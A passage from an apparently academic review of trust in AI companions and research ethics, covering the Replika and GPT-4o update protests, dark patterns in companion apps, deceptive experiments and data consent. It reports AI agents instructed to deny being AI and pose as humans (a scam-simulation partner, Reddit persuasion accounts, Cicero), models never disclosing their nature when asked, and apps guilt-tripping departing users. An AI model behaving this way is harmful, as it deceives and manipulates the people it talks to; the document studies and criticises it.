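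Researchers could treat this as a natural experiment, an event they did not arrange that affected many people at once. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from Replika communities in January and February 2023, using software to classify the emotions in each.

| Reddit posts | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
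| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Share mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Share mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. This is strong evidence that the removal upset people. Many of the extra positive posts were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting around the new filter.

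The evidence of harm to mental health is weaker. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from four to 63, but those 63 were among 9,721 posts, and different people may have posted before and after the change. Counting posts also can't show whether anyone's mental health got worse. The paper's summary nevertheless says that the event triggered "deteriorated mental health", although its discussion states that the comparison cannot establish causation.

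De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit, who reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users rated out of 100 how much they would mourn losing various things for ever. Replika scored 64, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite brand at 47. Users expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app, but to be equally disappointed at losing either.

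These users came from fan communities, and Replika's chief executive helped the researchers reach the second group. The first group also felt about as close to human colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests that they were more solitary than most people.

### A companion that seems to be someone else

After the update, many Replika users still had the same app, avatar and chat history but felt that their companion was gone. De Freitas and colleagues explain this through identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by deep traits such as morality and personality. Families of people with dementia, for instance, find a change of character more disruptive than a loss of memory. A companion that suddenly rejects its user may therefore seem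 like someone else.

To test the idea, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update to their own companion. Some read that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Their average mourning score was 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among people who read that nothing had changed. When the scenario also included an offer to restore the old version, the average for the cold companion fell to 39. The same offer raised the average to 16 among people who read that nothing had changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

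A further experiment with 302 users concerned improvements:

| Imagined update | Sense that the companion's identity had changed | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Understands language much better | 46 | 21 |
| Can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds of them at once | 57 | 40 |

De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but in the middle row, better language skills made the companion seem considerably different without causing much mourning. A sense of changed identity therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause mourning, and people may mourn mainly when the change feels like rejection or makes them less special. The participants were also predicting their feelings about an imaginary update, and they might feel differently a week after a real one.

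Replika restored erotic role-play in late March 2023 for people who had joined before February. The Reddit data end in February, so they cannot show whether people's trust in their companions recovered.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that OpenAI launched in May 2024 and used by default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. It announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

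Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable.

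Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Among posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also contained demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of other posts. But only 31 posts used such words, and angry people may use both kinds of language. Grief was no more common in these posts than in the others, which suggests that the protest over choice was partly separate from the mourning.

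The largest collection is in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which used a language model to sort 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and a post could count towards two reasons. The most common was trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship (37% of these posts), followed by the model's style and quality (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%).

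The leading category combines trust with attachment and loss, so it can't show how many people trusted the model. The posts also came from only 6,270 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts are therefore good evidence of the protesters' views, but they don't show how common those views were among ChatGPT's users.

Replika's change seems to have upset users more than ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a comparison of Reddit posts in which Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users and more often wrote that their companion's persona had gone completely. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back. This is consistent with the reaction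 depending more on the relationship than on the kind of product. However, Replika's users also lost a particular form of intimacy, so the two changes were not equivalent.

### Grief, or lost trust?

A user who is distressed after an update may no longer trust her companion because it rejected her and might do so again. She may no longer trust the company that changed it. Or she may be grieving for the old companion and still trust it.

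Good evidence shows that some users grieved. The Replika researchers read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad, and 40 of those posts linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether. GPT-4o users wrote farewells and eulogies. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments in Japanese and English, includes one from a user who had cried all morning because a bond was gone.

There is also evidence that users lost trust in the companies. Replika users asked for refunds, and a GPT-4o user told OpenAI's chief executive that this was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". The most common theme in Wu's collection, at 15% of the posts clear enough to classify, was how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether people could still trust it. Anger and grief often went together. After Replika's update, sadness was the most common negative emotion, but not reliably more common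 than anger or fear.

By contrast, there is little sign that people lost trust in the companion they remembered. They wanted it back, which suggests they still trusted it. Some clearly distrusted its replacement, though often because they doubted the new model's ability. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the GPT-4o protest as grief driven by attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This separates the two too sharply, because a person can mourn a companion and also be right that its successor writes worse stories.

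Where people place their trust depends on what they think the companion is. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of five Reddit communities, found that users separate the companion from the infrastructure that runs it, so they can blame the company and stay loyal to the companion. Lai describes an earlier study of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others mourned the companion as if it had died. GPT-4o's defenders seldom wrote about moving elsewhere, because many thought their companion could exist only in that model.

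This separation makes it harder to calibrate trust. A user may have good reason to think her companion is kind and discreet today, but the company can change the companion's behaviour overnight, so she is relying on the company even if she trusts only the companion.

Posts cannot show how much of each kind of trust people lost, because nobody had asked the same users before the change. A better study would regularly ask the same users how willing they were to confide in the companion, whether they believed its advice and how much they trusted the company, and would continue through the next update. Zhang's surveys could have caught such a change at Character.AI, but the researchers had no access to the company's records and could not tell whether it had altered its models between surveys.

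Companies may be able to reduce the distress by giving notice. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites earlier research in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement in 2026, but the number of posts still peaked around the day the model disappeared. This does not show that the warning failed, because by then the loss was final and the protesters were organised, whereas the sudden removal in 2025 had lasted only days.

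### What the apps encourage

Users' reports also depend on how companies design the apps. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five apps from the Irish and UK versions of Google's Play Store: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. These were the most popular apps that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise their characters. One researcher followed a script in each app as a new user, bought a subscription and then tried to cancel it. Two others independently annotated recordings of the later stages.

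They looked for "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer or mislead users for the company's benefit and at the users' expense. All five apps had many. The team counted 87 cases of missing, unclear or misleading information and 100 in which the app presented choices unfairly, for instance with a large button to subscribe and a tiny cross to decline. Paradot displayed a message that the character was forming memories of the user, but users had to pay to see them. The app also charged more for white skin tones than for others.

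The team recorded another 171 cases of humanlike design. Characters claimed to have feelings, suggested going out for coffee and professed a connection soon after the first message. Replika's character kept a diary of what it had supposedly done while the user was away. When told that the researcher was about to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the apps expressed sadness or asked why. These replies resembled the manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit.

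Some of these features could directly cause overtrust. Rauh and colleagues found misleading claims about what the characters could do, including a claim that they had "infinite" memory. A user who believes this may confide in a companion because she expects it to remember her circumstances, when it may forget them.

Other features make usage records harder to interpret. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. Someone who returns every evening may be doing so for the reward, so developers who treated daily visits as evidence of trust would partly be measuring the effect of their own incentives.

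The evaluation covers only what new users saw in November 2025. The researchers set up the accounts as male users looking for female characters, which probably affected how much sexual content they saw. They sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing became manipulation. Counting problems also gives a trivial annoyance the same weight as a serious deception. The researchers did not observe how users responded. They found complaints about similar problems in Play Store reviews, but they looked only at the 20 reviews that best matched each problem, so the reviews can't be used to estimate how many users minded.

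### Who is missing

Most of these studies reached people who had already decided that an AI companion was worth keeping. Participants in Zhang's survey had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, and about half had used it for over a year. The survey included people who later quit, but not those who deleted the app after an evening. Volpato's participants used AI for emotional support every week, and Replika's Reddit communities attract people who care enough about the app to discuss it.

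Surveying only established users can make companions seem more trustworthy than most people find them. Suppose 1,000 people download an app and 700 leave within a month, mostly because they find it dull or unsettling. If 240 of the remaining 300 say they trust it, the survey will report 80% trust, although only 24% of those who tried the app stayed and came to trust it. Including the people who left early could also change estimates of harm, because some may have left after a conversation upset them, and others because they felt better and no longer wanted a companion.

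People in serious difficulty may also be missing from these studies. Volpato and colleagues excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, and the heaviest users in Zhang's study were less likely to return for the second survey. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, examined 119 articles and found that problematic use correlates with symptoms of poor mental health. But they note that the most extreme cases come from news reports and lawsuits, which cannot show how common such cases are or whether the chatbots caused them.

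The surveys, interviews and donated chats included only adults. Rauh and colleagues cite a separate survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly.

To include people who leave, researchers would have to recruit users when they download an app and keep contacting them after they delete it. Companies know who leaves and when, but their records don't show why.

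## Deception about who or what the partner is

People who open Replika or ChatGPT know that they will be talking to software, but participants in experiments often know less about their partner. The students whose advisor always gave wrong answers did not know that it had instructions to mislead them, and half of the players in Mutzner's group experiment saw a program labelled "human".

Researchers hide who or what the partner is because people who know the truth may behave differently. To protect participants, an ethics board reviews the study before it starts, and researchers ask participants for consent. Afterwards, researchers debrief participants by explaining what was hidden and why, and usually let them withdraw their data. How much these steps protect people depends on the deception, which ranges from not disclosing a study's purpose to experimenting on people who don't know they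 are in a study.

### Hiding the purpose

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for about a month with "Day", a companion chatbot they had built. The participants knew that Day was an AI that mimicked human behaviour, but not that it followed a strategy. In some weeks it pursued a topic in depth even when the person tried to deflect it, and in others it got "bored" and changed the subject. Before each session, a second model wrote a psychological profile of the participant and a list of goals for the conversation, such as understanding the roots of one participant's guilt.

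Deception by omission means withholding a fact that participants would want to know, without stating anything false. It is usually the mildest kind of deception, but how serious it is depends on the fact withheld. A participant loses little by not knowing that a study is about conversational control. But a participant who didn't know that the chatbot was meant to draw out her guilt might have told it more than she otherwise would have.

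Day also made false claims about itself. It had instructions to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI. The consent form had already identified Day as an AI, so the denial probably fooled few people. Even so, five participants objected when Day claimed to have done physical things such as making coffee.

### Hiding that a teammate may be an AI

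In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) presented their experiment to 905 participants as an online collaboration and did not mention AI. Participants joined teams of three for a ten-minute text discussion, and in some teams one or two members were AI agents. Every member, human or AI, appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They identified 30.8% of the AI teammates, but they also labelled 27.6% of the human ones as AI, so they could barely tell them apart. The question suggested that some teammates might be AI, so even fewer participants may have suspected this during the discussion.

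The undetected teammates still had an effect. An AI instructed to be contrarian made people feel less safe about speaking up in the team, and raters judged the discussion worse. In teams of two people and one AI, a supportive AI improved the discussion. These effects remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each person had spotted the AI. Yan and colleagues see this as influence without awareness. However, they had no group that knew about the AI from the start, so they could not compare hidden and disclosed teammates. Adjusting for detection does not replace that comparison, because people who guessed correctly at the end had not been told at the start.

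The researchers' briefing only omitted information, but their agents impersonated people during the chat. The agents wrote casually, made occasional small errors and were instructed never to reveal that they were AI.

### People and props posing as AI

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is working by itself. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on moral dilemmas with 165 people. Some participants heard the answers of an "autonomous AI system" before giving their own. These answers were actually recordings in a robotic voice, played by an assistant. When the recordings included reasons, they swayed people almost as much as a group of six actors who all gave the same answer.

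The researchers wrote the answers to contradict what most people would choose, so the experiment shows the effect of believing that an AI holds a view, not how persuasive a real model would be.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, deceived people about AI without a hidden operator. They had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which they described in one round as normal, in another as enhanced with predictive AI, and in a third as using AI to read signals from the student's body. The students rested a hand on a fake sensor for the last of these. To make the story convincing, the researchers staged a connection error, and they also describe the signed consent form as adding to its credibility. A document meant to inform participants thus helped to mislead them.

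The students expected to do much better with AI, rating their prospects at about 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the normal mouse, but their speed and accuracy did not change. In trust research, a rating that people give before using an AI may therefore largely reflect what they think of the label. None of the students suspected the deception, even when the interviewer asked about it directly.

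*Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (Rosén, Billing and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have no standard practice for handling Wizard of Oz studies. It also warns that people who leave a study with false expectations of a robot may lose trust when real robots disappoint them.

A hidden operator would create a more personal problem with a companion chatbot. Many of the users Volpato and colleagues interviewed confided in AI because they felt safe from judgement. One of Yun's participants found some things easier to say to an AI than to a person who might be in his class the following week. If a person were secretly reading and answering, such users would be confiding in the kind of listener they wanted to avoid. Venerina's assistant only played recordings, so it was much less intrusive.

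### An AI posing as a person

In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks befriending or courting someone online before steering them towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage to test whether an AI could do it. For a week, participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers said both were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave it an invented job and family and instructed it to deny being an AI, and software added typing errors and delays to its messages.

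The 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI more than the human partner. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% (ten people) installed the AI's app and 18% (four people) installed the human's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so part of the difference may be due to the apps.

The ethics board approved the deception on four grounds. The risks were no greater than in everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who they are talking to. Telling participants the truth would have defeated the study's purpose, no design without deception was feasible, and participants would be debriefed immediately and could delete their data.

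The comparison with everyday messaging is the least convincing of these, because no university assures people that the strangers they chat with online are real. That assurance removes the caution that normally protects them. The argument about purpose is stronger, because victims of these scams do not expect an AI either. As precautions, the researchers screened people for distress, kept the conversations platonic, used automatic alerts and had staff check the chats twice a day.

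### People who do not know they are in a study

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. In 2022 Meta entered Cicero, an AI that negotiates in ordinary language, in 40 games on the website webDiplomacy. Cicero played with 82 people. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only one of them said in the chat that they suspected it was a bot, and they did so after a game had ended.

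Meta describes what it told these players in the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). The website carried a general notice that it took part in AI research and that people could play against AI in certain game modes, but nobody explicitly told the players that an AI was in their particular game. Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and it feared that players who knew would treat the AI differently. Several players in earlier games without conversation had said they tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

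After the experiments ended, Meta informed everyone who had played against Cicero and asked for consent to publish their conversations. By then the players could refuse publication, but it was too late to refuse to take part. The games ran from 19 August to 13 October, so some players may have waited almost two months to find out.

People who play Diplomacy expect lies about alliances and attacks, but they have not agreed to be misled about whether an opponent is a person. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a message in which Cicero claimed to have a girlfriend, which may have made its opponent trust it more as a fellow human.

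Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, as The Decoder reports, and the most successful version changed people's stated views 18% of the time. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Neither the forum's users nor its moderators, whose rules banned AI-generated comments, knew that an experiment was taking place.

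The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the study was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* quotes an instruction to the model stating that the users "have provided informed consent". This was false, so the researchers gave the model false information, as well as misleading the users.

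The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025 and complained to the university. Its ethics commission had issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, but judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university said that the commission had advised changes beforehand and had called the project "exceptionally challenging". The commission's advice was not legally binding. The commission said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments, and the university began examining its review process. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers.

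The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They contrasted the experiment with an OpenAI test of AI persuasion that used a downloaded copy of the forum. The OpenAI test didn't manipulate anyone on the forum, although it raises a separate question about consent to reusing people's posts.

The seven studies differed in what people agreed to and what they learned afterwards:

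| Study | What people knew or agreed to | What researchers hid | What people learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Chatting with an AI; others might read the messages | Day's strategies, profiles and goals | An explanation in stages, with a chance to withdraw or keep a copy of their data |
| Yan and colleagues | An online team task | That teammates might be AI | A full explanation, with contact details and support |
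| Venerina and colleagues | A task with an "autonomous" AI | That a person was playing recordings | That the AI was simulated |
| von Felten and colleagues | A clicking task with "AI" support | That there was no AI | A full explanation, with a second chance to withdraw |
| Gressel and colleagues | A study of online relationships, with some details withheld | That one partner was an AI | An immediate explanation, with the option to delete their data |
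| Cicero | A general notice on the website | That an AI was in their game | The truth once all the games were over, with a request for consent to publish |
| Zurich | Nothing | That there was an experiment | An announcement by the moderators |

### Why people object

The scientific case for deception is that telling people what their partner is changes the behaviour under study, as with the machine penalty. Researchers may also want to know how undisclosed AI, such as that used by scammers and operators of fake accounts, affects people in ordinary life. They cannot fully answer that question with an experiment in which everyone knows about the AI.

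Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) point out in *Bots as Virtual Confederates* that researchers deceive participants because they expect them to act differently if they know the truth. The deception therefore bypasses the participants' own judgement, and participants can object to it on those grounds. Researchers who hide a partner's identity can't then argue that it was a trivial detail, because they would have had little reason to hide it if it made no difference to how people behaved.

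This does not make every deception wrong, because the harm also depends on what people give while they are deceived. Yan's participants spent ten minutes discussing a survival problem or a film plot. Gressel's participants had personal conversations for a week, and people on r/ChangeMyView may have responded with real sympathy to an invented account of rape.

Krafft and colleagues explain that psychologists allow deception if its benefits justify it and participants eventually learn the truth, whereas economists generally forbid it. Economists mainly worry that people who have been tricked once may stop believing what researchers tell them, which would make later experiments less valid.

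Research on AI partners could be distorted if some participants don't believe what they are told about their partner. Suppose people cooperate 60% of the time with a partner they believe is human and 50% of the time with a machine. If three in ten participants don't believe the label "human" and treat the partner as a machine, cooperation under that label falls to 57%. The measured gap is then seven points instead of ten, although nobody's attitude to machines has changed.

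Yan's participants mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI, so doubt on this scale is plausible. It may have come from the question or from experience of AI elsewhere, and the study does not show that earlier deception caused it. But the risk that deception will make participants doubt later studies is greater on recruitment sites such as Prolific, which many research teams share. A laboratory with its own participants can build a reputation for honesty, whereas on a shared site participants' trust in one team depends on how the others behave. Venerina and colleagues report that none of their participants had been in a deception experiment before, and such people will become harder to find if more researchers use deception.

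The damage can reach beyond research. After the Zurich experiment on persuasion, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were not talking to bots. The experiment may have made the forum less useful to people who relied on it for honest argument.

Krafft and colleagues cite surveys in which both economists and participants considered omission more acceptable than explicit deception. The distinction is useful for judging a researcher's instructions, but less useful once an AI starts talking. Krafft and colleagues note that even a bot that "likes" a post expresses a preference it doesn't have, and they consider a bot that professes love clearly unethical.

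### Telling people more

Researchers can instead tell people that their partner may be a person or an AI, and let them decide whether to take part. Dvorak's experiment suggests that this does little harm to the results of short games, since the mere possibility that ChatGPT was deciding did not reduce cooperation.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero, used players who knew the study's purpose, had consented and could withdraw at any time. Researchers asked them to mark which players they thought were AI and which messages they thought were lies, which made suspicion measurable. However, players who are looking for the AI may not play as they normally would, which was Meta's original concern.

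The warning could matter more in a long relationship. Someone who spends a week wondering whether a new friend is real may never trust that friend enough for researchers to study how trust grows. Gressel and colleagues could have tested this by warning half of their participants. The warned participants would not have resembled scam victims, but comparing the two groups would have shown how much a warning protects people.

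Researchers can also ask people to agree in advance to incomplete information. Gressel's participants accepted that the researchers could not disclose everything beforehand. But agreeing to missing information is different from agreeing to false information, and the researchers told them that both partners were people. A more honest agreement would state that the study may include false information about the partners. The US rules on research with human participants, known as the Common Rule, already require something similar before brief, harmless experiments on adults that use deception can be exempt from full review. Participants must agree beforehand that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purpose, or misled about it.

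Such a warning could make people doubt everything they are told, even what is true. A recruitment site could reduce this problem by asking members when they join whether they would accept studies that involve deception. Their consent would then be separate from any particular experiment, although those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

Yun and colleagues used staged disclosure, which reveals a deception but does not avoid it. In an interview after the month of chatting, each participant first reviewed their own conversations with Day, then read anonymous excerpts from other people's, and finally saw the profile, memories and goals that had guided the chatbot. This let the researchers record what people believed before the truth could affect their memories, and then see how those beliefs changed.

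The method was not fully candid either. Participants had agreed that others might read their messages, but they did not know that other participants would see excerpts during the interviews. The study also had no group that learned everything at once, so it can't show that gradual disclosure is easier to accept.

### When the truth hurts

A debriefing normally corrects a false belief and leaves the person no worse off. For example, von Felten's students learned that a mouse was an ordinary mouse. In companionship research, participants may falsely believe that someone cares about them, and correcting that belief ends the relationship.

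One of Gressel's participants briefly suspected that the AI partner was not human, but believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects. After learning that it was an AI, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The human partner had also followed a similar seven-day plan based on scammers' methods, as part of a job, so a complete explanation would undermine both friendships.

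Gressel and colleagues report no adverse events, but their alerts and daily checks covered the chats, which ended before participants learned the truth. The monitoring could therefore have missed distress caused by the debriefing. Researchers who expect participants to become attached should also contact them days or weeks afterward. The study offered to delete participants' data, which protects their privacy but doesn't reverse the effects of a week of deception.

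When Gressel and colleagues told participants that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one, a result the researchers attribute largely to hindsight. Hindsight may leave people overconfident. Someone who thinks she could have spotted this AI may be less careful with the next one, so a debriefing should explain how convincing the deception was.

The truth about Day affected participants in different ways. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another didn't care, comparing Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. A third would have preferred not to know, because he would keep looking for the chatbot's tricks. Most participants still credited Day with adapting to them. They had known from the start that Day was an AI, so they had less to lose than someone who believed she had befriended a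 human.

If a participant trusted an AI because she thought it was a person, a debriefing that lowers her trust brings it closer to the level the AI warrants. The debriefing does harm if she also stops trusting honest researchers or real people online. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to measure trust in the AI, in researchers and in people online before the study, after the debriefing and again some weeks later.

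### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Users must learn this no later than their first interaction, unless it is obvious from the context. A companion app that lets its characters pass as human would therefore break the rule.

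The Act exempts AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. This probably covers an AI teammate that a university builds for one experiment, but not a commercial companion that a company uses to run experiments on its customers. A separate exemption for development before release excludes testing in real-world conditions, so companies cannot avoid the Act by describing a trial of a new product as research.

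Article 50 also does not cover the reverse deception, in which a person or an ordinary device poses as an AI. Von Felten and colleagues argue that regulation should also cover companies' marketing claims about AI, since these shape people's expectations before they use a product.

The models themselves offer little protection. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions they had used for their fake partner, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the partner was an AI. Those models are now old, but the test shows why a legal duty has to fall on whoever builds the system and writes its instructions.

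For academic researchers, the main duties come from ethics boards and professional codes. In the United States, the Common Rule allows a board to waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Krafft and colleagues expect many experiments with hidden bots to need such a waiver. They also recommend that researchers break a website's terms of service only if the research question cannot be answered any other way, the benefits outweigh the harm, and the board has approved it first. The Zurich researchers' committee could only advise them, and they went ahead without asking the people who ran the forum.

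## Consent when play and chat become research data

Even people who know exactly what their partner is may not know where the record of their play or conversation will end up. People who join a university study normally give informed consent after researchers explain the purpose and risks. Someone who installs a game or companion app instead accepts the company's terms of service, usually with a single tap, and those terms may let the company use the record for research or to train AI.

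### What users and participants agree to

Terms of service are a contract setting out what a company may do, and no independent committee reviews them first. Rauh and colleagues read the terms and privacy policies of the five companion apps they had tested. Those for Linky and Nomi allowed people's data to be used for "any purpose", which Rauh and colleagues argue breaks EU data protection law because it requires companies to collect personal data for specific purposes. Linky, Nomi, HiWaifu and Paradot could also change their terms immediately, without telling users. Researchers who want to use data for something new would normally have to go back to their ethics board, and often to the participants.

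Gao and colleagues published the text that players read before giving signed consent in the two experiments with AI teammates in *Honor of Kings*, and the two versions are almost identical.

| | *Honor of Kings* consent form | Five companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on playing with AI; statistics "only used for academic research" | "Any purpose" at Linky and Nomi |
| Risks | A separate statement about identity leaks | Terms implied that users were responsible for their own safety |
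| Leaving | Players could stop at any time if they felt unwell | Four apps were unclear about how to unsubscribe |
| Deletion | On request to the game provider, at any time | Linky and Nomi left out required information about users' rights |
| Sharing | Nobody would learn the player's identity | HiWaifu was unclear about sharing messages with third parties |
| Training AI | Not mentioned | Unclear |

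The consent form was short and easy to follow. It did not tell players which kind of agent they would have in each match, but knowing this could have influenced their ratings, and they lost little by not knowing.

Participants in research can usually leave for any reason, but this consent form mentions stopping only for people who feel unwell. Players received $5 at the end of each match, but the form does not state whether someone who left halfway would lose that money.

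The promise of deletion is also hard to interpret. To protect players, the researchers received only statistics without names and had no access to anyone's identity. If nobody can link those statistics to a player, nobody can delete that player's matches. The game provider may have been able to trace players through the special accounts supplied for the experiment, but the form does not state whether deletion would reach the researchers' copy.

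The phrase "academic research" may also have misled players about who would benefit. The ethics committee that approved the first experiment belonged to Tencent, the researchers' employer, although the paper calls Tencent a "third-party organization". The same paper describes a plan to put the agents into the game's teaching mode. The researchers used the players' statistics to evaluate the agents, not to train them, so they may have kept their promise in a narrow sense. But the results also helped the company judge a product, which players would not have guessed from the form.

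The consent form does not mention the people whose play trained the AI. The AI allies learned which commands to send by training on recordings of matches by the top 1% of players. The game provider authorised the use of these recordings and removed the players' identities, but Gao and colleagues describe no separate request to the players themselves. These players therefore had less say than the 30 people who tested the finished agents.

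### Recordings of ordinary play

Melhart, Togelius and colleagues write in *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) that players are often unaware of what data games collect about them, because the collection is part of the game's environment. They also distinguish data that a game records from data that an algorithm infers. A log may show only that a player waits longer before her next match each time she loses, but a model could infer that she is frustrated or likely to spend money. The law protects such inferences less well than the data behind them, and a player can't correct a wrong inference she doesn't know about.

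Microsoft trained Muse, a model that generates game scenes and controller inputs, on recordings of *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game from its studio Ninja Theory. The studio made the recordings between September 2020 and October 2022. In their *Nature* paper on the model, Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025) report that players agreed to the recording when they accepted the game's licence agreement at their first login. Microsoft's ethics review board approved the use of the recordings for this research, and the team removed players' Xbox identifiers.

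The review board was a safeguard because it considered this particular use of the data, but it could not consent for the players, and the paper mentions no separate request for their consent. Few people who logged in to a combat game in 2020 could have expected their matches to train a model that generates new gameplay. An in-game message could have explained the plan and let them refuse.

In October 2025, a user of the gaming forum ResetEra reported that Gaming Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for people playing on Windows, was sending Microsoft text taken from screenshots, and that a setting for training models on text was on by default. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Microsoft replied that the assistant took screenshots only while a player was actively using it, and that the company did not use them for training. Microsoft added that it might train AI on what players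 typed or said to the assistant.

If Microsoft's account is right, part of the dispute came from an unclear label. A player who sees a setting about training on "text" cannot tell whether it means her conversation with the assistant or everything written on her screen. The difference matters because a screenshot can include a private message from a friend or an unreleased game that the player has agreed to keep secret.

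### Why companion logs are harder to protect

Researchers can make an ordinary game log fairly anonymous by removing the account name, which leaves mostly positions, times and button presses. Someone might still recognise a famous player from an unusual style, or match the times to public tournament records, but they would learn little about the player's life from the log.

In a companion log, the conversation itself can identify the user. Suppose a woman writes that she is the only midwife on her island and that her husband moved out during the ferry strike. Removing her name would not stop her neighbours from recognising her. Researchers could also remove the job, the island and the strike, but then they might no longer understand why she asked the chatbot for advice or whether the advice was good. The log also contains private information about her husband, who never agreed to take part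 in the research.

TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains that long, emotionally candid conversations are valuable because companies can use them to train chatbots to sound more human and keep people engaged. It adds that these conversations can include confessions and discussions of self-harm, and are hard to anonymise when they are linked to an account. Character.AI's chats were also linked to the user's profile, IP address and, for people the company had flagged, risk scores, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

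Ethics boards often bar academics from publishing transcripts for these reasons, even when participants donated them for research, but companies don't need a board's permission. Chai, whose app tried to delay users' goodbyes, has posted its users' conversations online for outside developers to train models on. As a result, it can be easier to get conversations from people who merely accepted an app's terms than from volunteers who gave informed consent.

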